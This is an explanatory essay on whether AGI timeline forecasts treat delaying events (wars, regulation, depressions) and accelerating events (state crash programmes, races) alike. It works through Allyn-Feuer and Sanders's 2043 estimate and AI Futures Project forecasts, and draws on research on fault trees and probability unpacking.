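# Delaying and Accelerating Events in AGI Timeline Forecasts: Are the Two Treated Alike?

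## How delaying and accelerating events enter a timeline forecast

An AGI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at human level, though forecasters define it differently. Many of them forecast a narrower milestone that they expect to come first, usually the automation of programming, because they think AI that can write AI software would speed up everything after it. Forecasts mostly start from trends in how quickly companies add computing power and how quickly the software improves. Events such as wars, new laws and government crash programmes could also delay AGI or bring it forward, so a forecaster has to find some way to account for them.

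### Medians and deadlines

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible arrival dates, then publishes one or two numbers that summarise the spread. These may include the median, which is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and the probability of arrival by a given deadline. The examples in this section use a toy forecast that gives a 10% chance of arrival in each of the ten years from 2031 to 2040. The probability of arrival is then 20% by the end of 2032, 50% by the end of 2035 (the median), and 100% by the end of 2040.

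Forecasters publish both median dates and deadline probabilities. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In that August's follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his colleague Brendan Halstead reported that the group's model gave a 70% chance of reaching the same milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

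The mode, the single most likely year, is a third number that people easily confuse with the median. Forecasts of arrival dates are lopsided because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), Eli Lifland's median for the arrival of a "superhuman coder" (a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder) was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so it extended four years before the median and more than twenty after it. When a forecast has such a long late tail, the mode usually falls before the median. *AI 2027* depicts one of the most likely years, and its authors' medians were later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they complained that The Guardian and several other outlets had compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians, which makes their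 views appear to have changed more than they did.

### The baseline

The baseline is the forecast before the forecaster adds any separate event. It usually continues trends in compute, spending and algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Forecasters use it to measure progress because, according to Epoch AI's research collection *AI scaling*, systems have kept improving as developers put more compute, power and data into training them. It is a rough measure. The AI Futures Project, whose own model depends on a version of it, now calls the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

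A baseline also has conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic's headline forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe such as a nuclear war or pandemic, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. These conditions all rule out delays, but the forecast has no similar condition excluding a government decision to speed up AI development.

Many forecasters also publish an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts the model's baseline for whatever the model leaves out. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. He later told readers of the AI Futures Project that part of this gap allowed for the chance that the model's reasoning was confused or its framework was poor, so the whole gap shouldn't be read as the expected effect of wars and regulation. Such adjustments can also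 make a forecast earlier. In January 2026, his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out AI's contribution to designing hardware and to the wider economy.

Forecasters are not always clear about what their own baseline includes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it had been unclear whether the group's dates were for the actual world or for one where AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The group's supplementary material implied the first, while some authors had explicitly assumed the second, which the group has now adopted. A reader who subtracts some probability for regulation is right to do so if the forecast leaves regulation out, but counts it twice if the forecast already allows for it. The update illustrates the new definition with a government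 that does not step in to slow AI down. It is still unclear whether "as fast as is technically feasible" also covers a government that fully backs AI development.

### Three ways to add an event

A derailment is a discrete event outside the baseline that would delay AGI, such as a severe depression that dries up investment. A boost is a discrete event outside the baseline that would bring AGI earlier, such as a cheap theoretical discovery that suddenly unlocks latent abilities in existing systems. Levin and Maas (2020) take that possibility seriously in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. A forecaster can quantify either kind of event in three ways, and the choice matters more than it might seem.

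The simplest way to include an event is to take the probability of AGI by a given date and multiply it by a factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this for depressions in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They suppose a 10% chance of a severe depression within twenty years and a 50% chance that it would push AGI past 2043. The risk of derailment is therefore 5% and the factor is 0.95, which would lower a 50% forecast to 47.5%.

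A factor for avoiding a derailment can never be larger than 1, so this method has no natural place for a boost. Unlike a derailment, which affects arrivals that would have met the deadline, a boost affects those that would have missed it. In the toy forecast, a crash programme that saves two years would move the arrivals of 2036 and 2037 inside the 2035 deadline. Those two years hold 20% of the probability, so a 10% chance of such a programme adds 2 percentage points, raising the forecast from 50% to 52%. The forecaster has to add that term deliberately or work it into one of the other factors.

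The second way is to shift the arrival date by some number of years. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines work, used judgment to push its date for superhuman coders out by "~1 year", mainly because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or the leading companies might stumble or have other priorities. The adjustment is loose, since the two medians Schwarz reports, January 2032 and November 2033, are 22 months apart.

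A more explicit version gives the event a probability and a size. Suppose the toy forecaster sees a 25% chance of a war that would delay AGI by four years, whenever it was otherwise due. Without the war, the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is still 50%. With the war, it is 10%, because only arrivals originally due in 2031 would still happen by then. The weighted average is 40%, and the median moves from the end of 2035 to the end of 2036. The war therefore multiplies the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 by 0.8. For a deadline at the end of 2040, the factor is 0.9, because the probability drops from 100% to 90%. Each factor applies to one particular deadline and has to be recalculated for any other.

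The third way is to change the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project does this when it compares reality with its scenario. *AI 2027* places the automated coder about 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, it takes 2.9 years, which gives early 2028.

The same arithmetic works for an event with a start and an end. Suppose AGI is ten years of baseline progress away. A war that begins after four years and halves the speed for four years delays AGI by two years, to year twelve. A crash programme that begins at the same time and doubles the speed for two years brings AGI forward by two years, to year eight. If AGI were only three years away, neither event would change its arrival date. A fixed shift in years leaves out this dependence on timing, whereas modelling a change in speed requires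 the forecaster to specify when the event starts and how much work is left.

Small changes in the pace of progress can also shift forecast dates by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. If compute grows along OpenAI's own projection, they find in one case that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend would suggest. This delay comes from slower investment rather than a war or a law, but an event that restricted compute would slow progress in the same way. The size of the delay depends heavily on their model, which ties algorithmic progress to compute investment. They assume that AI will not improve its own software so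 fast that the supply of chips stops mattering, and they describe their experimental support as limited.

### Wars, states and races

A two-way shock is a single event that can both delay and speed up AI. The standard example is a war over Taiwan, discussed in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert on China. The author expects that a war would almost certainly slow AI down by cutting off chips, and cites one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and another that world microprocessor output would be stuck at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. But the author also thinks that American or Chinese leaders might recognise the importance of AGI during the war and start secret national projects. They might equally attack each other's fabs and data centres, which would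 delay AI further. The author accepts that AI forecasters can reasonably leave such shocks out of a model, but rightly says they should tell the reader when they do, and ideally say how likely the shocks are.

Those secret projects would be a case of state mobilisation, where a government uses money, legal powers or command to speed up AI development well beyond its usual support. Its strongest form is a national AGI project, in which the state pools compute and talent to build AGI. For example, in the "China Wakes Up" section of *AI 2027*, set in mid-2026, the Chinese Communist Party consolidates the country's AI projects and makes compute a priority. An August 2026 update from the scenario's team, who note that they are not China experts either, said that this did not seem to have happened.

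A mobilisation counts as a boost only if money can buy progress at the time. Levin and Maas say this depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily researchers can split it into parts and work on them in parallel. If the field still needs one or two deep ideas, thousands of extra staff will mostly get in each other's way. Once the remaining questions are well defined, a state can "sprint", which means, very roughly, running a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. They suggest that a sprint might shorten a path of ten years or more to between three and a half and eight years, a range they draw by analogy from the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

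A race shock is an event that convinces a state that a rival may reach AGI first, such as American intelligence learning that Beijing has secretly begun a sprint. Levin and Maas explain why the reaction could be abrupt. As long as governments believe that no amount of funding would get them to AGI soon, they give up little by cooperating and have little reason to stop. A few theoretical advances could change that belief, and each government would then have to worry about what the others have concluded. A race shock affects the AGI date only through the state's response, which could be sabotage or an offer of talks as well as a crash programme.

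### Is a forecast that lists only derailments too late?

Suppose a forecaster gives derailments separate entries but gives boosts none. On one view, the resulting forecast is too late. In the toy example, the war lowered the chance of AGI by 2035 by 10 percentage points, and a list of only delays has no entry that could raise it again. On this view, a national AGI project is as far outside the trend as a war is, so leaving it out biases the forecast toward later dates.

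The other answer is that the baseline already includes the boosts, because the trend comes from years in which companies were racing each other as hard as they could. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. That is about half of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas in 2020 took as the scale of a state sprint. A forecaster who extends such a trend has arguably already assumed a crash programme and has only the interruptions left to list.

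How a forecast should treat government support depends largely on what the forecaster thinks would happen to the trend without it. Whitfill and colleagues point out that compute may not keep growing at its current rate through 2030. If the baseline assumes that it will, a government that starts paying for chips in 2029 might only maintain that growth, and adding the programme separately would count it twice. If the baseline assumes that growth will slow, the programme is an acceleration left out of the forecast.

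## Checking whether a published forecast lists delays but not boosts

Anyone judging a forecast therefore has to check first what the forecaster has already built into the trend. A possible sign of unequal treatment is a list of separate events that includes only derailments or only boosts. Such a list is quick to spot, but it usually takes much longer to find out whether the forecaster ignored the other side or accounted for it elsewhere in the calculation.

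### The five steps

1. List every event that the forecasters treat separately from the trend. An event belongs on the list if they give it a probability, a factor or a number of years, and also if they say that the forecast assumes it won't happen. Purely illustrative stories don't belong, since they never enter the arithmetic.

2. Mark the direction of each event. Go by the effect the forecasters gave it. A war that appears only as a delay goes down as a delay, even if it could also speed AI up.

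3. Search the other inputs for effects in the opposite direction. A forecast with no entry for an investment boom may still assume that chip production grows far faster than it does today, which comes to much the same thing.

4. Ask whether the forecasters judged each event in both directions. A forecaster who wondered whether war could bring AGI forward, and decided it almost certainly couldn't, may publish the same number as one who never wondered. A reader usually has to go through the argument behind the number, or ask the forecaster, to find out which it was.

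5. Recompute the forecast without the event terms. The difference is the total effect of the events on the list. It is no guide to how much the events missing from the list would add.

### A forecast with ten steps

The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is good to practise on because they state every term. They wrote it for a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and they forecast "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. In practice they take this to mean most human work for under $25 an hour. This is a much higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense, because an AI that outperformed people at everything would still not meet it if it cost too much to run.

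They break the path to AGI by 2043 into ten steps and give each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The first five are technical. They give a 60% chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms, 40% that someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans, and 16% that the cost of running them falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent. They also give a 60% chance that someone develops cheap, good robots and 46% that chip and power production expands massively. The other five are events the world has to avoid.

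| Event | Chance of avoiding derailment | Something that would push the other way | Where the forecast might already include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Subsidies, faster permits for fabs and power plants | Possibly in chip and power growth |
| AI-caused delay | 90% | AI that speeds up AI research | Partly in the technical steps |
| War | 70% | A state crash programme, an international race | No explicit probability |
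| Pandemic | 90% | None obvious | None |
| Severe depression | 95% | An investment boom | Partly in chip and power growth |

All five events on the list are delays. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also include an appendix with 20 scenarios in which transformative AGI fails to arrive and two in which it succeeds. These scenarios are illustrations and don't affect the product, so their imbalance shouldn't count against the forecast. Successes also make up about 9% of the scenarios, well above the forecast probability of 0.4%.

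### Where the boosts could be hiding

An unlisted boost is most likely to be included in the estimate for chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a world on track for transformative AGI builds fabs and power plants far faster than today's world does. Their tables for wafer and power production include rows for fast growth, which they say already contain part of the growth that AI itself would cause. Sanders said afterwards that their estimate for chip production would have been much lower than 46% if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps. When another reader asked whether they had simply extrapolated from past technologies, he replied that they had assumed early AGI would rapidly accelerate both progress and investment.

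The forecast therefore already includes at least part of an investment boom, so a reader who added the boom as a separate boost would count some of it twice. It's hard to say how much.

A government programme is a trickier case. Its cause differs from that of a commercial boom, but both add to the same chip supply. If the fast-growth rows already describe close to the most that the industry could physically build, state funding for fabs adds little to the 46%. The programme might still raise the odds on the algorithms, or on the 16% step, where the cost of running an AGI has to come down. The third step of the check therefore has to be done separately for each input, because a forecast can include the full effect of a crash programme on chips and none of its effect on research.

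### Was war judged in both directions?

War deserves the closest look because it is tied for the largest of the five risks and is the standard example of an event that could either delay or speed up AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40% and expect about 75% of such wars to delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI, so the table lists a 70% chance that it doesn't.

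Their main concern is an invasion of Taiwan, which they expect would drastically cut the output that TSMC can devote to AGI for many years. Sanders later explained why recovery would take so long. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would have to bid for capacity at Samsung, and Samsung would have to find out how far it could get out of its existing contracts. Engineers would then rework the chip designs for Samsung's factories, produce new masks and fix the early manufacturing problems. Someone would also have to build new fabs for all of TSMC's other customers, while investors might prefer to wait and see whether the fighting spread.

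This list is plausible, and every item on it is a delay. The rest of the war section doesn't include any accelerating effects either. The remaining 25% of severe wars, which cause no delay in the forecast, could in principle include a few that speed AI up, but nothing in the section suggests that the authors meant this.

They judged that a world on track for transformative AGI would face higher risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk from natural pandemics. So they considered how AI progress could make each event more or less likely, but this check is about how the events could affect AI progress. For war, they considered only that it could delay AI.

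### The forecast without its events

The arithmetic for the last step is short:

- Technical steps: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106, or about 1.06%
- Avoiding all five events: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377
- Both together: 0.0106 × 0.377 = 0.0040, or 0.4%

Without the derailing events, the forecast would be 1.06%. The paper's title claims less than 1%, so strictly speaking the claim depends on those events, but only barely. Dropping the war term alone would give 0.57%. The authors would be extremely sceptical of AGI by 2043 in any of these cases, because the technical steps divide the probability by about 94 and the events divide it by less than three.

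The same factor of 0.377 would take far more percentage points off an optimistic forecast. A reader who gave the technical steps a 50% chance and kept the five event terms would end up at 19%. But that reader can't simply reuse the terms. In the discussion of the paper, Ben West pointed out that if most of a forecast's probability lies in the last few years before 2043, a delay of a couple of years is enough to miss the deadline. This holds for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who think that even a successful path would take nearly all the available time. The more optimistic reader presumably expects many of the arrivals in the 2030s, and most of those would still meet the deadline after a two-year delay, so that reader would have to estimate the war term again.

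### Objections to the one-sided list

The authors invited readers to criticize their numbers, and several did. Erich Grunewald objected most directly to the asymmetry. He could think of ways a great-power conflict over Taiwan would raise the chance of transformative AGI, but the framework had no easy way to account for them. He acknowledged that the authors might have included such effects in the other steps. Still, he thought the final estimate would tend to be too low if effects that lower the chance get their own steps while effects that raise it are included in other steps or left out.

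When Sanders asked for a number, Grunewald guessed there was about a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. His estimate would be higher if the war began by about 2030, and close to zero if it began in 2041. This makes sense, since a government needs years to turn a wartime decision into chips and results.

Grunewald's 20% is a guess at the chance that a war speeds AI up, and the forecast also needs a guess at how much. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20% applies to all severe wars. With a 40% chance of such a war, 8% of possible futures contain a war that speeds AI up. In about 99% of those futures, transformative AGI would have missed the deadline without the war. If the war brought it inside the deadline in one of every twenty such cases, it would add 0.4 percentage points, doubling the published forecast. If it did so in one of every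 two hundred, it would add 0.04 points, too little to notice. So Grunewald is right that the framework leaves out something that could matter, but his 20% alone doesn't show that it does.

Grunewald also disputed the authors' assumption that half of all severe depressions would derail transformative AGI. He saw no sign that past financial crises had affected the growth of AI models, their datasets or the ratings of chess programs, and suggested one in ten instead. That would raise the probability that no severe depression derails transformative AGI from 95% to 99%, and the overall forecast from 0.40% to 0.42%. A list that includes only delays can also exaggerate them, but here any exaggeration makes almost no difference to the forecast.

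The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a more basic difficulty. He wanted to know what the 70% for war was a probability of, and asked whether the authors thought that a war would make AGI impossible. Sanders replied that of course it wouldn't, and that the essay said so. Christiano concluded that the 70% was really a ratio between two forecasts, one made with war explicitly in mind and one without. On that reading war is a consideration that lengthens the timeline, quite unlike a step such as inventing the algorithms, and he thought it would make sense to list the considerations that shorten timelines too. (He did expect disruptions to slow progress more often than they speed it up.)

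His reading also helps with the check, because a ratio between two forecasts, unlike a chance of avoiding derailment, can be larger than 1. A forecaster who thought war's accelerating effects outweighed its delays would use a war term above 1. The multiplication works the same way, which suggests that the one-sidedness comes more from how the authors phrased the question than from their use of multiplication.

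### Conditioning, and a two-sided version

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection to the event terms. Each probability is supposed to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and he thought the authors had not applied this fully. If the world has massively expanded chip production, it probably depends less on Taiwan, so a 30% risk of derailment by war looks too high. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have stuck too closely to today's distribution of production. Halving the war risk to 15% would raise the forecast only slightly, from 0.40% to 0.49%.

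Ngo made a similar point about regulation. Rules strict enough to derail AGI would probably also slow work on algorithms and hardware, so if that work has succeeded, regulation was probably lighter. If the technical estimates already allow for the chance of strict regulation, the regulation term counts that chance a second time.

He also found the order of events confusing. The technical steps have a combined chance of about 1%, so if they all succeed by 2043, they will most likely do so just before then. That leaves little time for a derailment afterwards, yet the authors put the combined risk at 62%. Sanders answered that the derailments come earlier. Multiplying the probabilities of the technical steps gives the chance of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the event terms give the chance that nothing does, in a world that would otherwise get there. A pandemic in 2025 could therefore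 count. This is a coherent way to set up the forecast, and it removes the worry about subtracting regulation twice. Ngo complained that the authors applied it inconsistently, because in places they seemed to assume that AGI already existed when they judged how likely a derailment was.

He then proposed a forecast with both sides in it. It needs the chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens, the chance that something derails a world that is on track, and the chance that something "rerails" a world that isn't. By rerailing he meant an event as extreme as a derailment that puts the world on track for 2043 after all. He gave three examples: an international race towards AGI, a superintelligent but expensive AGI that supplies the missing breakthroughs, and economic growth so strong that it floods AI with investment. With a 5% chance of each, and treating them as independent, the chance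 that at least one rerails the world is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The forecast becomes

0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 ≈ 0.14

which is over thirty times the published figure.

Sanders did not dispute the structure. He replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly given probability to such scenarios, that doing so was very reasonable, and that it leads to much higher numbers. His reply confirms that the event list is one-sided because they didn't estimate boosts separately.

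The 14% is itself too high, however. Ngo defines a rerailed world as one that is only back on track, so a war or a pandemic could still derail it. Applying the factor of 0.377 to those worlds as well lowers the total to 5.7%. His third example also overlaps with the growth the authors had already assumed in chips and power. If the race is the only boost and rerailed worlds can still be derailed, the forecast is about 2.3%.

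Even that relies on the 5%, which is the chance that a race both happens and brings transformative AGI by the deadline, so it assumes more than it seems to. Ngo acknowledged that if the forecast's low odds of being on track are right, most worlds that miss 2043 miss it by decades, and an event would have to save many years for them to meet the deadline. But he said that rerailments of just 1% each would still raise the forecast to around 3%. If the derailments are applied to the rerailments too, the figure is 1.5%.

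Another reply by Sanders makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect without guessing at rerailments. Their forecast for 2100 is 41%, and when a reader asked about 2053, he guessed about 3% "without much thought". A boost that saved ten years would turn the probability for 2053 into the probability for 2043. So on Sanders's own figures, even a boost that was certain to happen and certain to save a full decade would only raise the forecast from 0.4% to 3%. With a 10% chance of such a boost, the forecast is

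0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.66%.

That is a gain of 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.17 from removing the war term. A single boost of this kind would matter more than the largest derailments on the list, so its size was no reason to leave it out while including war. But a decade is a lot to save, and the result is still below 1%. Ngo said he cared little about the difference between 1% and 3%. He cared whether the answer was 3%, 30% or 60%, which he thought depended mainly on the technical steps.

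### Other published forecasts

Few forecasters multiply the probabilities of their events as openly as this. The table compares the estimate with four others, all from people associated with the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Forecast | Separate events | Direction | How they enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic, depression | All delays | Five factors multiply the chance of meeting a 2043 deadline |
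| Lifland and Jurkovic | Large catastrophe, slowdown by governments or companies, supply chain disruption | All delays | The headline forecast assumes that they don't happen |
| FutureSearch, as reported by Schwarz | Government intervention, invasion of Taiwan, trouble or other priorities at leading companies | Mainly delays | A shift of about a year, by judgment |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | None among the four numbered reasons for its revision | No events to mark; the revision itself made the forecast earlier | Measured trends and model inputs |
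| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Government slowdown | Delay | The forecast assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible |

Five forecasts are too few to establish how common one-sided lists are in the field, especially since four of them share authors or contributed to the same project. They still show that the list alone is a poor guide to the direction of any error, because forecasts can include the same events in ways that have opposite effects.

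FutureSearch adjusts its forecast for delays, and so do Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which makes AGI later or less likely in their forecasts. If they have left out boosts that belong there, their dates are too late or their probabilities too low. Lifland and Jurkovic name much the same delays but exclude them from their headline forecast. Someone who takes that headline as a prediction for the real world, where wars and regulation can happen, will expect AGI too early, unless the missing boosts are at least as large as the missing delays.

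The fifth step of the check can also fail when a forecaster has blended the events with other judgments. FutureSearch's two medians differ by more than its adjustment for outside events, so removing that adjustment from the later median doesn't give the earlier one. A reader would have to ask FutureSearch what else went into the later date.

### Speed-ups that enter through the trend

The accelerating influences in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision are easy to find, but none of them is on a list of events. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's changed too. They gave four numbered reasons. First, they switched to a newer version of the time horizon measurements published by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. Second, they added results for three recent models. Third, they shortened their estimate of the time horizon's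 doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Fourth, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

These changes can move a forecast date as far as a substantial war or crash programme can. If an automated coder were ten doublings away and the trend continued, it would take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one, which is 15 months less. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly another six months at the faster rate. The group's actual model is more complicated, but these rough figures show how a forecast can move by more than a year with no outside event.

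Competition between companies may have contributed to the faster trend, and the AI Futures Project also pointed to commercial demand. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. If either competition or demand has already shortened the doubling time, it doesn't belong on a separate list of boosts. A government effort to pool the companies' chips would belong there, because nothing like it could have affected the measurements yet.

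A reader also should not treat the reasons for a revision as a complete list of what the forecast contains, because forecasters explain what has changed since last time. They would have no reason to mention a chance of war that was in the old forecast and remains in the new one.

### When the missing events are delays

The group's August 2026 update has the strongest asymmetry in the other direction. Its dates assume the fastest feasible progress, so they exclude deliberate slowdowns by definition. Anyone who wants to forecast the actual date has to add those slowdowns, which can only make the date later.

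In that update, Halstead's adjusted forecast gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a government slowdown that would delay any arrival past that date. The probability then falls to 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. Halstead gave 80% for January 2035, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay any arrival past that date would lower this to 64%. A shorter slowdown would lower it less, because in many of the cases where the coder would have arrived before 2030, it would still arrive by January 2035.

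Boosts could add much less probability here than in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2043, because only 20% of the probability lies beyond January 2035, compared with more than 99% beyond the deadline in their forecast. Even a state programme that was certain to happen, and that moved half of that 20% to before January 2035, would add only 10 percentage points. A reader could add that much only if the group's dates don't already assume such a programme.

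## Does listing only delays make a forecast too late?

A forecaster who lists only delays may be relying on a general allowance for the unexpected to cover events that could speed up AGI. Psychologists have tested such allowances and found that they are usually too small, which suggests that listing only delays makes a forecast too late. But some later experiments found the opposite effect, people also tend to neglect delays, and the arithmetic depends on where the deadline falls. None of the experiments involved AGI forecasts, so they apply here only by analogy.

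### Causes left off the page

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the numbers. A group of 93 people saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) plus a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two smaller groups of students did the same with three of the named branches missing. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

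Students who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". Mostly they didn't, and neither did a group of professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if the missing share had moved there | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
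| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points on the full tree, but "other" rose by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of that. The second group of students moved 28% of the missing share to "other", and the mechanics moved 41%. The rest went to the branches people could still see. The first group, for example, blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% on the full tree.

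The estimates had to add up to 100, unlike estimates for a list of delays and boosts. But a second study avoided this problem by asking how likely a starting failure was at all, and people who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely.

An AGI forecaster who names five derailments and leaves the boosts to "model uncertainty" is in much the same position as the students with the pruned tree. If the same fractions applied, the forecaster would give boosts between a sixth and two fifths of the probability they would have given them after writing them down. I wouldn't put any weight on the exact fractions, but it is plausible that forecasters give boosts less probability when they don't list them.

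The mechanics did better than the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who know a subject well are less biased by a pruned tree, though they still don't adjust fully. An AI forecaster may know a lot about chips but still have less relevant experience than a mechanic, who has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start.

The experiment compares people's estimates with other people's estimates, not with a count of what actually stops cars from starting. So although the estimates depend on which causes are listed, the experiment can't show that the full tree gives the right answer.

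### Unpacking a delay

Unpacking means replacing a general category by a list of its specific cases. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain why it can change a probability. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to its alternative A, is

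P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Unpacking can add support by reminding people of cases they had forgotten, or by making the cases they remembered more salient. Tversky and Koehler found that the judged probability of H goes up when H is unpacked and down when A is.

Suppose a forecaster gives 5 units of support each to "AGI by 2040" and "AGI after 2040", so the forecast for AGI by 2040 is 50%. The forecaster then unpacks only the second hypothesis, into war, regulation, depression and everything else, and its support grows to 7. The forecast drops to 5/12, or 42%, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the world. Unpacking the first hypothesis too, into causes such as a crash programme or an investment boom, might bring the forecast back up.

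Listing a cause can raise people's estimates of it even when they can't take the list as a hint that the experimenter thinks the cause matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit gave no hint about the answer, yet the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%. So a forecaster who writes their own list, without hints from anyone, could fall for the same effect.

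The problem gets worse as the list of delays gets longer. Many people are reluctant to give an event they have named a probability below, say, 5%. If a forecaster gives each of several independent derailments a 5% chance and multiplies the chances of avoiding them, five derailments remove 23% of the original probability, ten remove 40% and twenty remove 64%. A long list of accelerating events would exaggerate in the other direction, so making the two lists equally long wouldn't necessarily correct the forecast.

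### When unpacking lowers the probability

Unpacking a category into specific cases does not always raise its judged probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that unpacking into typical cases had no effect, while unpacking into untypical cases lowered the probability.

An earlier, smaller experiment by three of the same researchers shows how this works. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions followed by a question. One described Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets, others that she hates "tarantulas or some other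 types of pets", and others that she hates "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions are about the same event, that Sarah hates some type of pet.

Across all the descriptions, the average answer was 56.2 for the general category, 57.3 when the question named a typical case such as tarantulas, and 44.6 when it named an atypical one such as horses. The paper's explanation is that people already picture the typical cases when they read a general category, so naming tarantulas adds nothing, while naming horses makes them include a case they find hard to believe.

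To a forecaster, a war over Taiwan is a very typical delay, so naming it might not change how likely they think a delay is. Naming a less typical one, such as a solar storm that wrecks the power grid, could even make a delay seem less likely and so make the forecast earlier.

Two more groups of students in the same experiment first studied a list of words that included the tarantulas or the horses, which they were told was for a memory test, and then answered the general question. Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0, about the same as without the list, so having a case fresh in memory made a difference only when the question mentioned it. A forecaster who has just read a scenario about a national AGI project may therefore still leave it out when estimating the chance that AGI arrives early.

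Which result matters more depends on how the forecaster uses the list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average the support for different cases when they judge by resemblance, as with Sarah, and add it up when they judge by frequency. A forecaster who looks at a list and then picks one number for "delay" could be doing either. A forecaster who gives each event its own probability and then combines them is adding, so Tversky and Koehler's result is more relevant. Most of the lists with explicit numbers, including Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, work this second way.

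Even so, the effect may not be large. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that greater detail can often make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. The extra detail makes the description harder to process, and people take that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Professional AI forecasters have already heard many times about the risk of a conflict over Taiwan, so listing it may not make a delay seem more likely to them.

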